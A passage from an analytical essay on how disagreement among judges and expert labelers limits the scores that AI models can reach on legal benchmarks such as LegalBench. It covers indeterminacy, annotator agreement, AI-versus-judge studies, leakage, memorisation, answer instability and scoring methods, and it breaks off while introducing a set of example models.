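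Fischman uses judges' grant rates to compare these views without first deciding which is right. He divides claims into those the law requires a judge to grant, those it requires a judge to refuse, and those it leaves open. Suppose that in his seven-judge court the law requires judges to grant 25% of claims and leaves 10% open. A judge who never makes a mistake must then grant between 25% and 35%. The judge who grants 60% must be wrong on at least 25% of claims, and the one who grants 10% must be wrong on at least 15%. Across all seven judges, the average error rate is at least 8.6%.

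Nobody knows how many claims the law requires a judge to grant, so Fischman tries every possible number and keeps the one that gives the lowest error rate. Repeating this for every possible share of open claims produces what he calls the indeterminacy-error curve. He reports both ends of the curve for the seven-judge court, and the same calculation gives the points between them.

| Share of claims that are open | Smallest possible share of wrong decisions |
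|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0% |

The curve reaches zero at 50% because the grant rates of the strictest and most generous judges differ by 50 percentage points. If neither judge is ever wrong, every claim they would decide differently must be one the law leaves open.

For the New York asylum claims, the curve starts at the 20% minimum that applies if every claim has one right answer. If a fifth of the claims were open, at least 10% of decisions were wrong. It is possible that no decision was wrong only if at least 84% of the claims were open. (That is slightly less than the 87-point gap between the extreme judges' recorded grant rates, probably because of Fischman's correction for small samples.)

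Dworkin's view puts the court at the end of the curve where the minimum error rate is 20%. The realist definition leaves no room for legal error, so Fischman places it at the other end, where at least 84% of claims are open. Hart's view fits anywhere between the two. The data can't show which view is right, and the true error rate could also be well above the curve. It would be as low as 20% only if the judge with the median grant rate were right about every claim.

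Judges tend to call about one in ten cases hard. If the same share of these asylum claims was open, Fischman's figures imply that at least about 15% of decisions were wrong. So if few of the claims were open, the judges made many errors. A hard case is not necessarily open, since Dworkin thought that even hard cases have right answers. Asylum judges must also decide whether to believe the applicant, so "open" here includes claims where the evidence would support either finding, and "error" includes disbelieving someone who told the truth.

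The limit of about 80% on a judge-blind model's score is the same at every point on the curve, because it depends only on the rulings. But the meaning of the missing 20 points, and what anyone could do about them, varies along the curve. Fischman describes a similar dispute over immigration courts. Some scholars recommended better training for judges and closer review on appeal, which should reduce errors. Stephen Legomsky expected only marginal improvement from these measures, partly because he thought many of the claims were open. In a benchmark, better-informed experts could correct errors in the answer key, but a second group of experts would probably also split on open questions.

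Researchers could test whether disagreement comes from error by giving experts more time and each other's arguments, then asking them to answer again. If the experts converged, that would suggest some of the first answers were mistakes, but it wouldn't prove it, because people also converge to avoid conflict, as appeals judges sometimes do.

### Whether anyone can measure open law

Allen (2015) argues in *Empirical Doctrine* that observation can't reveal how often legal rules determine the result. Researchers can measure how predictable rulings are, but judges may rule predictably for reasons unrelated to the rules, such as shared politics. To find out whether the rules required a result, a researcher would need a standard of legal correctness, and Allen argues that any such standard would violate basic features of the legal system being studied. Dworkin made a related point about searching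 the law reports for cases with no right answer. He argued that every opinion claims one side has the better case, and that any example one scholar offers will be disputed by another.

Because of Allen's objection, the share of open cases can't be calculated from an agreement rate. If judges agree on 95% of cases, the law may require those results, or the judges may share a habit. But Fischman's curve doesn't depend on knowing the correct answer to any case. It only excludes some combinations of openness and error, such as 5% of the New York claims being open and 5% of the decisions being wrong. It doesn't contradict Allen, because it is also consistent with every claim being open and the rules deciding nothing.

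Surden's *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* has the more modest aim of describing how determinate legal decisions are in one context relative to another. That could help a benchmark builder decide which areas of law need several labelers per question. But if the comparison rests on how predictable outcomes are, Allen's objection applies to it too.

Some scholars would assume that when nearly all judges would decide a case the same way, their answer is correct. Fischman cites the legal philosopher Brian Bix, who defends this on the ground that if law is a matter of social fact, a consensus among judges settles what the law is. The assumption is sensible for routine questions, and it would let researchers put an upper limit on the error rate. But it rules out by definition shared mistakes that a capable model might catch, such as overlooking a section of the statute on deposits. Fischman accepts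 that most judges could be wrong where the law is out of date or the legal system is dysfunctional.

Judges can also be unsure what counts as a mistake. *The Uncertain Judge* (Cox 2023) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts saying at a hearing that he had "never quite understood" how to evaluate whether a decision was wrongly decided. Cox argues that a judge who is unsure which theory of judging is correct should sometimes follow one that seems less likely to be right, if it treats a wrong ruling as much more serious. A ruling in an answer key may therefore differ from the judge's own best guess about the law. Cox thinks such doubts often don't change the outcome, because judges agree on so many cases.

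### Matching the court and being right

If every case has one right answer and the answer key records the ruling of one randomly chosen judge, the expected score of a model that is always right equals the judges' average accuracy. A model that copies the judges' typical decisions can score higher, as in the seven-judge court.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, each with one right answer. On 90 of them, 95% of judges answer correctly. The other 10 concern a deadline that the legislature has repealed, and only 20% of judges know about the repeal.

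| Who answers | Legally correct | Expected match with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Model that always gives the judges' most common answer | 90% | 93.5% |
| Average judge | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| Model that is always right | 100% | 87.5% |

The ceiling is 93.5%, and the model that is always right scores slightly below the average judge. If the remaining 20% of judges also forgot about the repeal, the ceiling would rise to 95.5% and that model's score would fall to 85.5%. Disagreement data would make the benchmark look more reliable because every judge would be making the same mistake. A ceiling measured against court rulings therefore limits how often a model can match the courts, but not how often it can be right about the law.

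A legal realist would object that if every local judge applies the old deadline, that is the deadline that matters to a client. A lawyer does need to know what the court will probably do, but also needs to know whether the ruling would survive an appeal, and a model that only copies the local judges can't help with that.

Sometimes the right answer also depends on who is deciding. Until the Supreme Court rejected the background circumstances rule, trial judges in the Sixth Circuit had to apply it because it was circuit precedent. A model that refused to apply it in a case there would have been right about the statute but wrong about how the trial judge should have ruled.

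## Disagreement among the lawyers who label and grade benchmarks

Most legal benchmarks rely on lawyers to label texts or grade a model's work. A ceiling estimated from court records applies to such a benchmark only if the lawyers did the same task as the judges, had the same information and hold a similar range of views. LegalBench rarely meets these conditions. Hazy Research's *Task organization* lists one LegalBench task on the outcomes of Canadian tax appeals, but dozens of others concern the wording of contracts. Dissents and reversals can't show how often two lawyers would disagree about whether a clause grants audit rights.

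Disagreement can differ widely even in cases from one court. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights split on about 7% of alleged violations. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, gave two experts in human rights law the facts of 40 cases from that court. For each alleged violation, the experts predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. The researchers measured agreement between the highlights with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Across 76 pairs of a case and a Convention article, kappa averaged 0.24 and never exceeded 0.56.

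This figure would matter for a benchmark that tested whether models can find the decisive facts. It doesn't set a ceiling for predicting verdicts, because two people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Xu and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to missing context. The experts wanted to know, for example, which complaint was the main one and which part of an article it fell under. The court's judges would have known both.

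The amount of disagreement also depends on which questions are chosen. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026), two legal experts judged whether passages from French court decisions applied a particular article of the Civil Code without citing it. They disagreed on 339 of 1,015 pairs of a passage and an article (33.4%), and a third expert settled those disputes. To make the benchmark hard, the researchers had included only pairs that OpenAI's o3 model classified as implicit citations. When the same experts labeled 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, they disagreed on only two.

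o3 had accepted about a tenth of the 40,566 candidate pairs. If these samples are typical, the experts would have disagreed on about 5% of all the candidates. With one expert's labels as the key, the ceiling would be between 95% and 97% for the full pool and between 67% and 79% for the benchmark.

### How often researchers report disagreement

Benchmark users can rarely look up these rates. Daniel Braun's 2023 review of legal machine-learning datasets found that all of them discarded conflicting labels and kept only a final answer. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025) cites Braun on the uneven quality of legal annotation and adds that most earlier studies of formalism in judges' reasoning published neither their coding manuals nor their agreement rates.

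*SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews automatic graders of written legal answers and finds that few studies report how much the human graders agree. The table shows four that do.

| Benchmark or study | What the experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench (US) | Three attorneys marked 341 checklist items as met or not met | Kappa 0.64 |
| BenGER (Germany) | Three reviewers graded 45 case solutions | Intraclass correlation 0.63 |
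| LEXam (Switzerland) | Three experts graded exam answers | Weighted kappa 0.49 |
| Thai bar exam study | Three examiners graded 15 essays | Krippendorff's alpha 0.36 |

All four measures equal 1 when agreement is perfect, but their formulas differ, so small differences between rows mean little. The Thai figure rose to 0.75 where the grading rules were explicit, which suggests that unclear instructions caused much of that disagreement.

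The ceiling implied by a kappa depends on how common each answer was. If the attorneys marked half of the Legal Research Bench items as met, a kappa of 0.64 means two attorneys disagreed on 18% of the items. The ceiling for an answer key made by one attorney would then be between 82% and 90%. If they marked 80% as met, they disagreed on 11.5%, and the ceiling would be between 88% and 94%.

Nagl also warns that studies often measure AI graders and humans against different standards. In BenGER, an AI grader's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of the three reviewers' scores. This is higher than the 0.63 reliability of a single reviewer, but averaging three reviewers raises reliability to about 0.84. A perfect grader could reach a correlation of about 0.91 with that average, so the AI grader still had considerable room to improve.

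Lawyers may agree much more on narrow questions, as Kapoor and colleagues expected, but the evidence is thin. For *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three analysts with litigation experience judged whether a cited authority supported the passage that cited it. They agreed strongly, but only ten citations in each dataset had labels from all three. Even if they had agreed on all ten, the true share of citations that divide them could be as high as 26%. The researchers had also deliberately corrupted many of the bad citations, which may have made them easier to spot. Agreement was much lower in *JUDGEBERT* (2025), where annotators judged how well one sentence preserved the legal meaning of another. They agreed on only 26% of the items, with an alpha of 0.10.

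### Whether models fail where experts disagree

If expert disagreement explains a model's low score, the model should make more mistakes on the questions experts disagree on. Floro and colleagues found this pattern. Their best system, which combined four language models, wrongly identified 66 pairs as implicit citations. The first two experts had disagreed on 45 (68%) of these false positives, although they disagreed on only a third of the pairs in the benchmark. When Floro and colleagues ranked the pairs by a different method, the experts had disagreed on 15 of the 23 false positives in the top 100.

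The 68% figure exaggerates the pattern. A false positive is possible only when the recorded answer is no, and the third expert settled 314 of the 339 disputes that way. Disputed pairs made up 56% of all pairs recorded as no. Among those recorded as no, the system wrongly flagged 14.3% of the disputed pairs and 8.4% of the undisputed ones.

The system made many more mistakes of the opposite kind. Its accuracy of 77% implies about 235 mistakes in all, so it must have missed about 170 implicit citations. The experts had disputed only 25 of the 450 pairs recorded as implicit citations. At least 165 of the 235 mistakes, or about 70%, were therefore on pairs that the first two experts had labeled the same way. Those pairs were 67% of the benchmark, so the system was no worse overall on disputed pairs than on undisputed ones. Unless other lawyers would reject labels on which these two experts agreed,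 disagreement can explain at most about 30% of the system's mistakes. A stronger system might avoid many of the rest, since none of the four models had more than about 8 billion parameters.

According to the third expert, 43% of the disputed passages only described facts or a party's claims. In one case, two experts thought a court had applied Article 1219, which lets one party to a contract refuse to perform if the other party's failure to perform is serious enough, and one expert did not. The court had written that a company had not shown it was permanently without electricity, so the company could not justify refusing to perform at all.

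Experts can also review a model's mistakes. Koref and colleagues' dataset contains 9,183 paragraphs from 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts. Legal experts labeled the paragraphs with eight types of argument, such as arguments from a statute's wording or its purpose, and an arbiter settled disputes. The best model at classifying these types had a balanced F1 score of 77.5 out of 100. Experts reviewed its errors in two of the hard categories and considered about half of them reasonable.

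This doesn't mean that the answer key is wrong in half of those cases, because a reviewer may accept an answer as reasonable without thinking it better than the recorded one. Some of the labels that the model matched may also be doubtful, and a review of errors alone would not find them.

### Lawyers who grade written work

Grading essays and memos leaves more room for disagreement than labeling clauses. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96. A model's correlation with one professor's grades could therefore reach at most about 0.76, compared with 0.98 for the average. In a German study, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 mock exams using a model solution. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same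 exam were 6.5 points apart on an 18-point scale.

A detailed scoring scheme narrows the differences between graders. In another German study, the spread was 2.94 points with a scheme and 5.25 without one. But graders who follow a scheme closely can miss a serious flaw. In a Polish study, an AI grader with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

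Researchers can also ask lawyers which of two answers is better. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with rubrics, which list what should earn or lose an answer points. The 30 tasks, such as drafting questions for a first client interview, came from a private benchmark built by the legal AI company Harvey. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to each task that were excellent, good or intermediate in precision, completeness and four other respects. They could then check whether lawyers' judgments matched the intended order.

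The 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience, gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. The quality ranking from their combined preferences had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended ranking, compared with 0.150 for their rubric scores. Each preference took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

The 0.908 greatly overstates how reliable individual lawyers were. They preferred the answer with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores put two answers in the intended order 54.2% of the time. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels on each task. If each chose the better answer 67% of the time and they judged independently, a majority of the 17 would choose it about 93% of the time. As with court panels, an answer key based on many votes is much more predictable than one based on a single person's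 vote.

Yang and colleagues also found that a lawyer's preference matched the majority of the others who compared the same two quality levels on the same task in 66.2% of cases. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers, so this figure measures agreement about quality levels, not particular texts. An AI grader that knew only the intended levels would therefore predict one lawyer's choice about two times in three, and one that read the texts might do better. For rubrics, they could compare 206 scores of the same answers and found a reliability of 0.442, which would limit a model's correlation with one lawyer's rubric scores to about 0.66.

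Some of the agreement may come from a shared preference for long answers. In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the answer with the higher intended quality was also the longer one. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after Claude had rewritten the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. The share who chose the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. They estimate that about two thirds of the excellent answer's original advantage over a coin toss was associated with length. They note that this isn't necessarily bias, because longer answers may be better if they cover more. But when the better answers are usually longer, high agreement among lawyers doesn't prove that they were responding to the quality of the legal analysis.

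### Professors' preferences between real answers

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, asked sixteen contract law professors who taught from the same casebook to judge answers written for students by other professors and by two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. The professors made 2,918 blind comparisons of answers to 40 questions. They preferred the AI answer in 75.3% of the comparisons between an AI system and a professor, and flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of professors' answers.

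When at least two professors judged the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from a professor, they agreed most often on policy questions, about 77% of the time, even though these questions have no settled answer. They agreed about 68% of the time on questions about what a case or statute says, and about 65% on both legal doctrine and hypothetical cases. Professors who disagree about the best policy can apparently still agree on which answer argues its position better.

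Part of this agreement comes from how often the professors preferred Gemini, which won 74% of comparisons on hypothetical cases. Two professors who each picked at random but chose Gemini 74% of the time would agree 62% of the time, only three points below the observed rate. On policy questions, the observed rate was at least 12 points above this baseline. Salinas and colleagues calculated the minimum agreement that a shared liking for AI answers would require on each question. They concluded that agreement was generally well above this minimum and that the professors shared a professional standard.

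These figures make it hard to distinguish good AI graders from poor ones on hypothetical cases. If two professors disagree 35% of the time, the ceiling on accuracy in predicting one professor's choice is between 65% and 77%. A program that always chose Gemini's answer would match that choice about 74% of the time.

LegalBench's successor will face the same problem. Guha writes in the announcement, *LegalBench2*, that most legal benchmarks, including the original LegalBench, treat answers as either right or wrong and assume that experts agree. LegalBench2 instead has several attorneys compare responses to the same task and combines their preferences into a ranking. According to the project's web page, LegalBench V2, the benchmark will test autograders, AI systems that assess the work of other AI systems. The autograder receives a task, the source material and two responses, and has to choose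 the response that an expert attorney would prefer.

The page compares two summaries of a court opinion. One puts the holding after two paragraphs of procedural history, and the other begins with the holding and points out its limits. Most litigators would presumably choose the second. But if attorneys agree only about as often as they did in JudgmentBench, even an excellent autograder may match a single attorney's choice only two thirds of the time. Guha also proposes separate leaderboards for individual attorneys. These could raise the ceiling, as knowing the judge's name does, if each attorney's preferences are consistent.

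### What an audit of LegalBench would have to show

Nobody appears to have published an audit in which different lawyers relabel LegalBench's questions, so the cause of the gap between 100% and the 88.56% on Vals AI's leaderboard is unknown.

An easy first step would be to compare which questions the leading models miss. When a label is wrong, every model that answers correctly loses points. If strong models mostly miss different questions, wrong labels can't explain much of the gap. If they miss the same ones, the labels may be wrong or the models may share a weakness, and only lawyers can tell which.

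The lawyers would need to see a mix of questions where the best model's answer matched the recorded answer and questions where it didn't, without knowing either answer. On a yes/no question that the model missed, a lawyer who rejects the recorded answer agrees with the model. The table gives two invented results for Claude Fable 5, treating LegalBench as a set of equally weighted yes/no questions.

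| | Key mostly at fault | Model mostly at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the lawyers reject where the model missed | 70% | 15% |
| Labels the lawyers reject where the model matched | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong labels in the whole key | 9.8% | 3.5% |
| Score of a flawless model against the current key | 90.2% | 96.5% |
| Fable 5's score against a corrected key | 94.8% | 88.5% |

A flawless model would score less than two points above Fable 5 in the left-hand column and eight points above it in the right-hand column. In the left-hand case, the plateau would be mostly due to the answer key.

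The questions on which the model matched the label matter because they outnumber the ones it missed by almost eight to one. In the right-hand column, they contain slightly more than half of the wrong labels. They also need a larger sample. If lawyers rejected four of 200 labels, the true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, so an audit might need to include 1,000 of these questions.

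Existing checks are much smaller. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports that a manual inspection of 50 training problems found one that was unanswerable because information was missing. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 11%, and 11% is about the size of LegalBench's gap.

An audit should also look for defects that raise scores, such as the leaked answers that *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) found in decisions from several national court registries. If a benchmark has both wrong labels and leaked answers, their effects on scores could partly cancel out.

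To separate mistaken labels from arguable ones, several lawyers would have to label each question, and the result would also depend on their instructions. The audit clause that lets a party enter "the information system" and use its data may count as a yes under the original labelers' rules, but a lawyer who hasn't read those rules may answer no. One group of lawyers could receive the rules while another received only what the model sees. If the group with the rules agreed with the answer key much more often, the questions would be leaving out information that the benchmark builder could add.

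## AI systems and judges tested on the same cases

When a model's answer differs from a ruling, the ruling alone doesn't show how many other judges would have agreed with the model. Researchers can find out by giving the same case to the model and a group of judges. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave one appeal to 31 US federal judges, and Posner and Saran (2025) later gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI*.

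The appeal came from a real war crimes case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment's four versions varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The portrayal, not precedent, influenced the judges. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the portrayal, as law students had done in the same experiment. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran's summary of the study, reports that they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

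As an invented example, suppose judges uphold the convictions of 80% of unsympathetic defendants and 40% of sympathetic ones, regardless of precedent. A model that considered only how the defendant was portrayed would match a randomly chosen judge 70% of the time. A model that always followed precedent would match 50% of the time, although a law professor might mark all its answers correct. The true rates are uncertain because the 31 judges were spread over four versions, with only about eight for each.

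Posner's later work used a drier question. Participants played a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a car accident. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models made no mistakes. Any departure from the law counted as an error. But where the law sets a flexible standard, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using the discretion it allows, so some of the errors counted against the judges may have been legitimate decisions.

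### Less variation than judges

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran six experiments with short written cases and collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models' decisions varied far less than the people's. They were also more extreme, in that the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to do justice, whereas people balanced the two. The models were slightly less rigid when asked to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own.

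How often a model agrees with judges can depend on a few words in the prompt. A low score may mean only that the model was told to apply the law when the answer key was a compromise.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), accepted by *Justice Quarterly*, makes a similar comparison for sentencing. In the study, 123 retired judges and three families of models sentenced offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper treats this average as a minimal standard and argues that models whose sentences are closer to it than the judges' are also closer to any plausible correct sentence.

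A model can be closer to the judges' average sentence than a typical judge is and still be further from the correct sentence. Suppose the judges' sentences average eight years with a standard deviation of two, and the correct sentence is four years. A model that always says nine years is one year from the average, while a typical judge is about 1.6 years from it. But the model misses the correct sentence by five years, and the judges miss it by about four. Being closer to the average than a typical judge is also not difficult, since a model that is always half a standard deviation harsher than the average would still manage it.

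### Forecasting the Supreme Court

In the best-known early contest to predict judges' decisions, a simple program competed with legal experts on the Supreme Court term that began in October 2002. Using six facts about each case, the program predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The experts got 59% right individually and 66% when their predictions were pooled. In 2017, Daniel Katz and colleagues reported 70% accuracy for a program tested on nearly two centuries of cases.

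Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on about 14 terms of lower-court decisions, briefs, oral arguments and votes, and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model predicted how each named justice would vote, so the judge-blind ceiling does not apply to it. It got 46 of 56 case outcomes right, or 82%. FantasySCOTUS, a website that pools people's predictions, got 76%, and always guessing "reversed" would have got 73%. The model's lead over the website is about three cases, and with so few cases its true accuracy could be from 70% to 90%. The website did better on individual votes, with about 80% to the model's 74%, but people could revise their predictions until just before the ruling, while the model's cutoff was the end of oral argument.

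Stiglitz breaks down the results for 54 of the cases by the final vote.

| Final vote | Cases | Model right | FantasySCOTUS right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 23 | 87% | 87% |
| 8–1 | 3 | 100% | 67% |
| 7–2 | 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 6–3 | 9 | 89% | 89% |
| 6–2 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5–4 | 8 | 75% | 75% |
| All divided cases | 31 | 77% | 71% |

The model did ten points better on unanimous cases than on divided ones, a difference of two or three cases. The gap may be even smaller, because Stiglitz also lists five unanimous rulings that the model got wrong, and five misses out of 23 would put its accuracy at 78%, not 87%. Six of the 23 unanimous rulings were affirmances, so a program that always guessed "reversed" would have scored 74% on them. On the 5–4 cases the model did no better than that program, because it got all six reversals right and both affirmances wrong.

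The unanimous cases matter most for the question of ceilings. All nine justices voted the same way, so disagreement between them at the time of the ruling can't explain the misses. Stiglitz suggests that some lopsided cases turn on narrow technical questions, or on a procedural point that nobody had stressed in the lower court. The 6–3 cases were easier because many of them divided the justices along familiar ideological lines. A vote count therefore says little about how hard a ruling was to foresee, at least at this Court. (On the European Court of Human Rights dataset, SV-ECHR, the model did do clearly worse on split votes.)

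Stiglitz also proposes using forecasts to find areas where the law gives little guidance, and names criminal procedure, where the model got six of ten cases right. Ten cases are too few to show that the law gives little guidance there. Allen's objection also applies, since justices can be predictable for reasons unrelated to legal rules.

General-purpose models behave similarly. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. They concluded that the usual accuracy figures overstated the models' skill, because much of their success in predicting individual justices' votes came from knowing the Court's ordinary ideological line-up. The models predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow grounds.

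Scoring is less settled for ordinary appeals. *Vichara* (2026), a system for predicting Indian appeals, counts an appeal as granted if the appellant gets any part of what they asked for, while the US federal courts count a partial reversal as an affirmance. The same prediction could therefore be right under one convention and wrong under the other. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark in which models write appeal judgments, uses an AI grader. Four legal experts checked the grader on 50 cases, and its agreement with them on the yes-or-no part of the grading had a kappa of 0.45. If yes and no were equally common, the grader and the experts disagreed on about 27% of the cases.

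### Leaked outcomes and remembered cases

A model can score above the ceiling if it has information that a forecaster shouldn't have. Suppose judges split 70 to 30 on every case in a benchmark, so that the ceiling is 70%. If the text reveals the result in a quarter of the cases, a model can get all of those right and 70% of the rest, for a score of 77.5%. The score is the same if the model instead remembers a quarter of the rulings from its training data.

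The first fault is leakage, where the text given to the model reveals the outcome. Watson and colleagues gave their annotators the example of a summary that says a claim "was struck out". *Multi-Legal-Bench* masked such words in court decisions from six European countries, but warns that structural cues remain. A masked score therefore only sets an upper limit on how much of a model's success comes from something other than finding the answer in the text.

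Leaks can also come from how researchers assemble the data. The 2017 forecasting program used the date of the decision, and a divided Court may take longer to decide. When Stiglitz reran the program on the 2024 term, it predicted 75% of cases correctly with all its original information and 73% with only what was known at argument, a difference of about one case. Putting cases from the same term in both the training and test sets can also leak information, since the program can learn from the training cases how the Court tended to rule that term. Siblings' cases may have had a similar effect in Zambrano's custody data.

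Stiglitz kept the test term out of training, and the underlying model, Llama 3.1, came out before that term began. But other leading language models extracted the information about each case from the filings. If any of their training data covered the rulings, the extracted information could have contained hints of the outcome.

The second fault is memorisation, also called contamination. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from programming contests, where GPT-4 solved most of the problems published before its training data ended and failed on the later ones. A sudden drop like this is strong evidence of memorisation, but a model that shows no drop may still have memorised answers, because its developer may have trained it on newer material too.

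Models have memorised a lot of case law. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the strongest models, given only a case's citation, could pick the correct holding well above chance. Yet hiding only the names and citations in a question lowered scores by just 0.5 to 5.7 points. Memory may have contributed more than that, because a model can recognise a famous case from its facts.

The usual safeguard is to test only on rulings made after a model's stated training cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that this can fail because developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, and a model may know about events up to a few months later. The release date is safer, provided the model can't search the web. All four of Stillwell and Harrington's models were released before the term they were predicting began. By contrast, Stiglitz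 cites a study by Amit Haim and colleagues in which general-purpose models got 76% to 82% of cases right for the term that ended in mid-2024. Any model trained after that date could have read the rulings.

### Changing the answer to the same question

Other faults, such as inconsistent answers, push a score below the ceiling. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions from real cases, each giving the facts and both sides' arguments and asking which party should win. They put each question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 several times, with the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, set to zero. All three models sometimes changed their answer to the same question. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

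When judges split 70 to 30, a model that gives the majority view 80% of the time scores 62% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), against a ceiling of 70%. The eight-point gap comes from the model, not from disagreement between judges. The table gives the same calculation for other splits, and for a model that answers five times and reports its most common answer.

| Judges who hold the majority view | Model always gives it | Model gives it 80% of the time | Most common of five such answers |
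|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 62% | 67.7% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 89.8% |

Wavering does not lower a model's score when judges are evenly split, but it lowers the score by 18 points when they nearly all agree. If models waver mainly on close questions, their scores will fall much less than the bottom row suggests. The last column also assumes that the five answers are independent, and a model with a mild bias towards the wrong side would become more consistently wrong if it took a majority vote of its own answers.

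The easiest way to test a model's consistency is to ask it the same question again, word for word. Kapoor and colleagues point out that reordering the examples in a prompt can change a model's performance by more than ten percentage points. If a benchmark reports only one run with one wording, readers therefore can't tell whether a model fell below the ceiling because of its legal judgment or because of the phrasing.

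### Steady answers that are wrong

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested legal readers without relying on a judge or lawyer for the correct answers. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts, described an event that would have triggered it, and asked readers to predict the missing term. The correct answer was the term in the signed contract.

Lay readers recovered the term about half the time, compared with a quarter expected from guessing. Law students did barely better, and experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time. The language models were right 88% of the time, and different models with different prompts kept giving the same answer. If one lawyer's answers had been the answer key, a model that recovered every term correctly would have scored only 59%.

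The models' agreement with each other is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. They were almost perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and right about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual, which still beat every group of people. If half the terms in a test were unusual, the models would score about 80% instead of 88%. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and models trained on similar contracts will share those expectations. When the parties wanted something unusual, several models could therefore return the same conventional term and all be wrong.

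The two mistaken judges in the deposit case agreed with each other, and a model that answers "tenant" every time is just as consistent. Rerunning it, or running a second model trained on much the same text, would not reveal the mistake. Finding it requires a source independent of the models, such as the statute or the signed contract.

When a case divides judges evenly, a model can always choose the same side without lowering its score. But if courts used a model that always ruled against the tenant in such a case, every tenant in that position would lose, whereas about half would win before human judges. Posner told the Chicago audience that in a close call he would want a human to flip the coin, so that people could argue about it.

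Even the most consistent models may change sides when the other side is argued better. In *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*, Oisin Suttle and David Lillis had two AI systems argue opposite sides of real appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales, while a third acted as the judge. Scottish Legal News reported in June 2026 that the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of cases on average across 20 combinations of models, and more than 90% in some match-ups. Larger models were somewhat harder to sway.

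Assuming the stronger advocate argued each side equally often, it would have won half the cases if advocacy made no difference. On that assumption, a 58% win rate means that the result depended on who argued which side in at least 16% of cases, and a 71% win rate means at least 42%. Suttle points out that a judge should be open to persuasion, since hearing the parties would otherwise be pointless, but should not be swayed by an advocate's exceptional skill. Human judges are presumably swayed too, and only an experiment with the same advocates and human judges could show whether the models are more easily swayed.

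When a benchmark includes the parties' arguments, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions do, a model's score depends partly on how someone summarised those arguments. The benchmark's builder could measure this effect by having someone rewrite the weaker side's argument, without changing the facts or the law, and counting how many of the model's answers change.

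## Scoring methods for questions on which experts disagree

When judges disagree about some of a benchmark's questions, its builders can score a model's answers in several ways, and these methods can rank the same models differently.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes/no questions. Judges are unanimous on 80 of them and divide 60 to 40 on the other 20. For each question the key holds the answer of one judge picked at random, so the ceiling is 92% (all 80 unanimous questions, plus 60% of the 20 divided ones). Four models take the test:

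- Model A always gives the answer most judges would give, and is always certain of it.
- Model B gives the same answers, but with a probability of only 60% on the divided questions.
- Model C gets 8 of the unanimous questions wrong and gives the majority's answer to the rest. It is always certain.
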